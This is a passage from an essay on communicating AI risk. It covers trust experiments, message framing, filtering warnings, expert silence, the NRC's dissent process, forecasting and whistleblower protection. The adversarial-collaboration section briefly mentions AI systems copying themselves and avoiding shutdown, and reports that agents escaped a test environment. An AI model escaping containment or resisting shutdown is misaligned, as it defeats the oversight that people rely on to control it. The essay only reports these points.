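Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by only 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The fourth experiment used immigration statistics, a more divisive subject, and people's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. The team then put a range in a live *BBC News* article about unemployment, and among 1,531 readers it didn't reduce trust in the number or the statisticians.

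*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 participants. But according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 8% and 20% of people in some older studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, although many more took it as a sign of honesty or competence.

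All these figures described the present, and the ranges were fairly narrow. Respected researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from below 1% to above 50%, and a reader might reasonably conclude from that spread that nobody knows. The team varied the width of its unemployment ranges and found little difference, but even the widest was tiny by comparison. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment is closer to the AI case in one respect, because it gave people probabilities of a future event. Overall, the evidence gives organizations little reason to replace a number with a phrase like "serious risk", and they can probably publish an honest range without losing much trust.

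### Messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, that tested the ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Participants saw five headlines about either AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

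The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. People considered those harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

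This is good evidence that a few headlines don't displace people's other worries. But a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI systems as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction theory but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

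In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* (April 2026), Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, described a British group's large test of alarming messages. He said the extinction message had largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment had worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children had moved people to act. Ng expected many such messages and wanted readers to be ready for them.

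His description closely fits a test reported by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though he may have meant a different one. They tested different themes on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, whose 2025 poll of about 2,000 people in each of five countries also put existential risk last. Respondents to that poll ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

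Ng treats such findings as a warning about propaganda, while Trippenbach and colleagues treat them as advice for campaigners. The findings don't show that the extinction message does any harm, since a message can rank last and still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues think public pressure over everyday harms will create demand for broader rules, but their test couldn't measure whether, for example, parents who write to Congress about chatbots will go on to support limits on superintelligence.

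They explain the poor result partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to what they already believe. This support is weak, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the theory's best-known effect. Their evidence from internet searches is better. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. But Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction drew a huge audience a year later, so the subject can sometimes hold people's attention.

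A longer explanation may also work better than a slogan. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more worried about catastrophe, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People asked to read an article tend to tell researchers that they learned something from it, so a fair test would need a comparison group and a second survey some weeks later.

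No published experiment seems to test how people react to AI protests, or whether a speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 50% loses more trust than one who puts it at 5%. AI safety organizations often argue about both questions, and either experiment would cost far less than some groups spend on video in a month.

### Which audiences?

The best-supported assumption about the general public is that people dislike groups that use extreme tactics. There is much less support for the fear that those groups will damage moderates' reputations, or for the hope that they will help moderates. Experiments also give little reason to think that stating plain numbers or supporting a policy greatly reduces trust in scientists, but endorsing a party does among people who support the other party.

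Organizations often restrain themselves for the sake of a small audience of officials and legislators, whom researchers rarely study. In one exception, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a demonstration, varying how many people took part, how united and committed they were, and how respectably they behaved. Large numbers and unity had the most effect on the politicians' opinions and on what they said they would do. Respectable behavior mattered less, which counts against putting more effort into tone than into turnout. But the result may not apply to private briefings about human extinction, which are very different from an ordinary demonstration.

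Legislators could be either more or less forgiving than survey participants. They have staff who can read a long report, and they meet the same advocates repeatedly, so one alarming sentence may matter less to them. But an opponent can use a legislator's contact with an unpopular group in a campaign advertisement, a risk that survey participants don't face. Until someone runs these experiments in legislative offices, organizations that soften their message for officials will rely mostly on their own experience of what officials seem to like.

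## How can an organization screen out bad warnings without losing good ones?

An organization that polices its own claims filters the warnings it receives from staff, members and outsiders, repeating some and dropping the others. Without good experiments on the officials it most wants to reach, it has to guess how strict to be, but simple arithmetic shows what that guess should depend on.

### A filter with invented numbers

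Suppose an organization receives 100 warnings and 10 of them are right. (The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) A strict filter on evidence passes half of the right warnings and 5% of the wrong ones. A lenient one passes 90% of the right warnings and 40% of the wrong ones. A filter on tone ignores the evidence and passes only calm warnings, which include half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.

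| Filter | Right warnings passed | False alarms passed | Share of passed warnings that are right | Right warnings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict on evidence | 5 | 4.5 | 53% | 5 |
| Lenient on evidence | 9 | 36 | 20% | 1 |
| Tone alone | 5 | 45 | 10% | 5 |

The strict filter misses five correct warnings and the lenient filter misses only one, but people who judge an organization by what it publishes will prefer the strict filter. If a missed warning does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the total harm is 5M + 4.5F with the strict filter and M + 36F with the lenient one. The lenient filter therefore does less harm when a missed warning is more than about 7.9 times as harmful as a false alarm.

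A false alarm does serious harm if it leads to a needless worldwide halt to AI development, so missing a real warning is not obviously the worse mistake, even when the warning is about extinction.

The filter on tone is the worst of the three. Only 10% of the warnings it passes are right, the same share as before any filtering, so the public hears fewer warnings without being able to trust them more. It blocks as many right warnings as the strict filter and passes ten times as many false alarms. It would do better if frightened people were wrong more often than calm ones, and perhaps they are, somewhat. But Andrew Wakefield reported his 12 cases in the careful style of a medical journal, so a filter on tone would have passed his paper.

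### What the arithmetic leaves out

How strict the filter should be depends heavily on what share of warnings are right. If only 1 in 100 is right, about 9% of the warnings that pass the strict filter are right, and a missed warning must do about 87 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify a more lenient filter. If 30 in 100 are right, it must do only about twice as much. Nobody knows the share for warnings about AI, so sensible people can disagree about how strict to be.

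Another assumption in the model is that people heed every warning they hear. After 36 false alarms, they may start ignoring some warnings. If they heed fewer than 5 in 9 of the warnings the lenient filter passes, they will heed fewer than five of the right ones. The strict filter then does better even at preventing disasters, provided that people heed everything it passes.

An organization would normally adjust its filter after seeing which warnings came true. It can't do that with warnings of extinction, and a good record on smaller claims is only weak evidence of being right about extinction.

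An organization can investigate a warning without publishing it. A false alarm that wastes a reviewer's afternoon does much less harm than one that reaches millions of people, so an organization can be lenient about what it investigates and strict about what it publishes. Suppose reviewers check all 45 warnings that the lenient filter passes, and confirm 8 of the 9 right ones and 4 of the 36 wrong ones. The organization then publishes 12 warnings, two thirds of them right, and misses only two right ones. This does better than the strict filter on both kinds of error, but it requires 45 reviews.

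### How silence distorts a consensus

Screening also changes what outsiders think the experts believe. If ten experts privately put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 80%, their average is 18.5%. If the two most worried keep quiet to avoid sounding like cranks, the average of the other eight is 6.9%. No one has lied, but a government that asks the experts gets a figure about a third as large as the average of all ten.

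Softening an estimate has a similar effect. If the two most worried experts both lower their stated estimates to 20%, the average is 9.5%, and it looks as though no expert considers catastrophe likely. The median, the midpoint of the estimates, changes less, falling from 7.5% to 5% if those two say nothing. It is a safer summary when some people may be hiding their views, though it doesn't show how high the highest estimates are.

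Silence among the least worried experts also misleads people. If the expert who estimates 1% and one of those who estimate 2% keep quiet, perhaps because their friends and funders all work on preventing catastrophe, the average rises to almost 23%. The change is smaller, but an official no longer learns that some informed people consider the danger slight.

Both kinds of expert appeared in a 2025 argument among laboratory staff. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urged employees who privately wanted a ban on AGI to say so openly. In the thread below the post, one person who favored speeding up OpenAI's work called the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". Someone who worked on improving Anthropic's models thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. A reader who heard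 from only one of them would get a distorted picture of what laboratory staff think.

*Big Picture AI Safety* had found the same problem in its interviews. It reported that the field was more split on important questions than an outsider might infer, and that many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. A later poll, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, surveyed 15 researchers as well as forum readers, partly because people in the field had such different ideas of what their colleagues thought.

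### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) gave the name "preference falsification" to publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you would reveal in a secret ballot. In his model, people choose the public position that maximizes R + N, where R is what the position does for their reputation and N is the satisfaction of being honest. The formula leaves out how much they care about the outcome, because one person's statement will hardly affect it. So a researcher who is terrified of extinction may still say nothing if she would lose a promotion by speaking and one more voice seems to make no difference.

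Such silence can end suddenly. In a group of ten worried researchers, the first might be willing to speak up regardless, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first speaks, and soon all ten have spoken. If the first researcher were slightly more cautious and also waited for one other person, nobody would speak, although the ten would hold the same opinions as before.

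Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran secure, and 16 months later he had left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately doubted it would succeed. A later article, *Now out of Never* (1991), applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves.

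People do hide their opinions. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 American students, 88% of whom said they had at some point pretended to be more progressive than they were to get on socially or academically. But a single instance would count, so the figure doesn't show how badly public opinion is distorted. Kuran's theory is also suspiciously easy to apply after the event. If nobody recorded people's private views beforehand, any sudden change in public opinion looks like a release of hidden views, even when people have just changed their minds.

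The laboratory staff in the 2025 thread disagreed about whether speaking up would have any effect. A Google DeepMind researcher said audiences should always assume that someone speaking for a large company is holding back, but also reminded critics that silence can reflect real disagreement. The researcher doubted that even 50 employees would publicly ask for every company, including their own, to shut down. Nate Soares answered that a dozen respected people in one laboratory would change what their colleagues felt able to say. The 1,200 employees who petitioned for slower development in July 2026 suggest that Soares was closer to the truth, though slowing down is a much milder request than shutting down.

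### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Dissenters need a way to raise concerns that doesn't require unusual courage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has one of the best-documented procedures for this. Staff can object to a draft through a process called non-concurrence, and they can file a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position.

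Under the rules in NRC (2023), a dissenter submitted a written statement of the agency's position, the objection to it, and the likely consequences of ignoring the objection. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous could ask a manager to submit it. A panel of normally three people then reviewed the case. One member came from a list the dissenter supplied, and the chair could not be the dissenter's boss. The panel and the dissenter first agreed on a written summary of the issues, which made it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the real one. Panel members were not supposed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives. A senior manager could reject the panel's conclusions but had to give reasons, and an employee could appeal.

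Staff rarely use the procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years, while the agency made at least hundreds of decisions a year. It surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. But the agency didn't survey the dissenters who had left, who may have been the unhappiest. In a survey of the whole staff, 18% worried that filing a dissent could hurt their careers, and another 46% weren't sure.

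Other surveys found worse problems. Government Executive (2014) reported that among staff who had filed formal objections, apparently mostly to drafts, 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. Lochbaum (2018) wrote in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that only 68% of employees in a 2015 survey felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum had long criticized the agency from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, but these figures came from the agency's own study. So a good written procedure doesn't by itself make people feel safe raising concerns.

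The NRC's dissent process has still caught mistakes. After an illegal waste shipment from the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington State, a dissenter complained that inspectors had been too lenient with the plant's owner. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel upheld at least one of the objections and could not understand why inspectors had accepted the owner's review of how far the problem extended. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* argued that poor regulation at Columbia and another plant, Cooper, might have gone unnoticed if staff had not filed dissents.

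Managers can weaken the procedure through their choice of panel members. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 dispute over letting the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days with one emergency generator out of service. The panel had one member from the dissenter's list and three chosen by management, and a majority sided with management. Management may well have been right, but a panel it had mostly chosen was a weak test of its position.

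The NRC has also considered how to tell whether the system works. Harrison (2018) pointed out in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that the number of dissents can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Few dissents might mean that managers listen well or that staff are afraid. Harrison also compared the NRC with other agencies and found that the Federal Aviation Administration allowed formal objections only about serious problems. Senior managers at the NRC wanted to keep filing unrestricted and put less effort into minor cases later.

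Speed has since become a higher priority. Lutz and Cole (2025) gathered former commissioners and staff for a group that promotes new reactors. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, the resulting paper, recommended keeping the dissent procedure but matching the effort spent on each issue to its importance to safety. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that the agency had cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Reviewers would work on nothing else until they finished, and a new screening tool would rank each issue by its importance to safety.

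Some of this is sensible, because a dissent that takes years to resolve helps nobody. But someone now has to judge how important a problem is before anyone has studied it properly, and the dissenter may be disputing that very judgment. The saving is also modest, because staff use the two procedures only about ten times a year. An AI safety organization could copy the older version cheaply, borrowing reviewers from another group if it were too small to have independent ones. An employee who thought a public statement understated the danger could then force a written answer without having to resign.

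### Minority statements and private estimates

A minority statement lets readers see a disagreement that a joint report would leave out. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his appendix. In it he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

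People remember Feynman's appendix because he was right, so it is weak evidence of how often dissenters are right. A less famous case is still in dispute. In 2002 a National Academies committee estimated that lighter cars, built partly to meet fuel economy rules, had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the evidence could not support such a figure. A 2017 study by Antonio Bento and colleagues found that the rules had saved lives on balance. The rules had increased the differences in weight between vehicles, which makes collisions more dangerous, but the benefit of a lower average weight outweighed that harm. Officials who had read the appendix in 2002 would at least have known not to treat the estimate as settled.

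Minority statements still require someone to dissent in public, which anonymous expert elicitation avoids. Organizers ask each expert for private estimates and publish the whole spread without showing who gave which number. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, they also send the experts a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then let them revise their estimates. Some organizers first test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well.

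Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) used such a test with 22 ice-sheet experts, whose combined estimates gave a range of 62 to 238 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions. The IPCC drew on that exercise for the severe outcomes in its 2021 report. This gave it roughly what it had lacked in 2007, a way to publish a worrying possibility without claiming to have calculated it. But the method only collects opinions, and experts who have read the same papers can all make the same mistake.

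Anonymous surveys can let AI researchers give their views without fear of embarrassment. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median chance they gave of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* includes a deeper objection that anonymity can't address, which is that most researchers have no settled probability in mind and simply supply a number when a survey asks for one.

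### Adversarial collaboration and scored forecasts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what its results would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in 2023. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

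Neither group moved much toward the other, and the organizers expected that answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap. That is disappointing, but the exercise gave both sides something specific to watch for. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment, anyone who had written down such a question in 2023 could check how close the event came to what the question described, instead of deciding afterwards what it proved.

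Scoring forecasts takes this further by recording who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If she softens it to 5% or exaggerates it to 35%, her expected score rises to 0.1825. Unlike critics and journalists, who rarely treat the two errors alike, the Brier score penalizes understatement and exaggeration equally.

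Scoring has already shown some forecasts of AI progress to be too conservative. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One question proves little about anyone's judgment, but an organization that published scored forecasts on smaller questions would give outsiders better evidence than its reputation.

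### Protection for AI company staff

Warnings from inside AI companies are especially valuable because outsiders can't see the same evidence. In 2024 reporters found that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then asked AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and freedom to go public if that failed.

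California's SB 53, the transparency bill that Encode had supported, has made part of this a legal requirement since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's AI Office opened its own confidential channel in November 2025.

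The California law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and it doesn't cover posts on social media. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and announced his fears on X, so the law probably wouldn't have protected him on either count. It also doesn't require a company to answer a dissenter's argument, as the NRC had to. It is too early to know whether staff trust the new channels, particularly after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The state's attorney general must begin publishing anonymous summaries of reports in 2027. A low number of reports could be either good or bad news, as Harrison warned about nuclear dissents.

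### Testing a disputed warning

Most people have to judge disputed warnings without a panel's help. They can start by asking whether the objection is to conduct, evidence or style. Bad conduct can justify removing a speaker, as the Center for AI Safety removed John Sherman, but it doesn't make the speaker's claim false. Bad evidence can justify rejecting a claim but not shunning the person. Critics who object only to the style can ask for a calmer version, but they then have to address its content. People often mix these objections together. A critic who keeps returning to someone's manner after hearing the evidence probably has no good answer to that evidence.

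It also helps to ask each side what would change its mind, and by when. A person who expects catastrophe might say they would reconsider if advanced models kept passing a particular safety test, and a skeptic might say they would reconsider if a model gained a particular dangerous ability by 2028. Some honest people will struggle to answer because their view depends on a long argument that no single result would overturn. They should at least be able to say which step they trust least. If only one side can answer, that is a reason to take that side more seriously, though not proof that it is right.

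Finally, an outsider can ask who gains if the warning disappears or spreads. An AI company may save billions of dollars if regulators ignore a warning, and a safety group may raise more money if regulators believe it. The NRC was right to keep dissenters' motives out of its panels' reviews, but motives matter more in choosing the reviewers. WHO left the question of airborne spread to specialists who had built their careers on the droplet theory. An AI company makes the same mistake if it lets its own executives decide which safety concerns reach the board.
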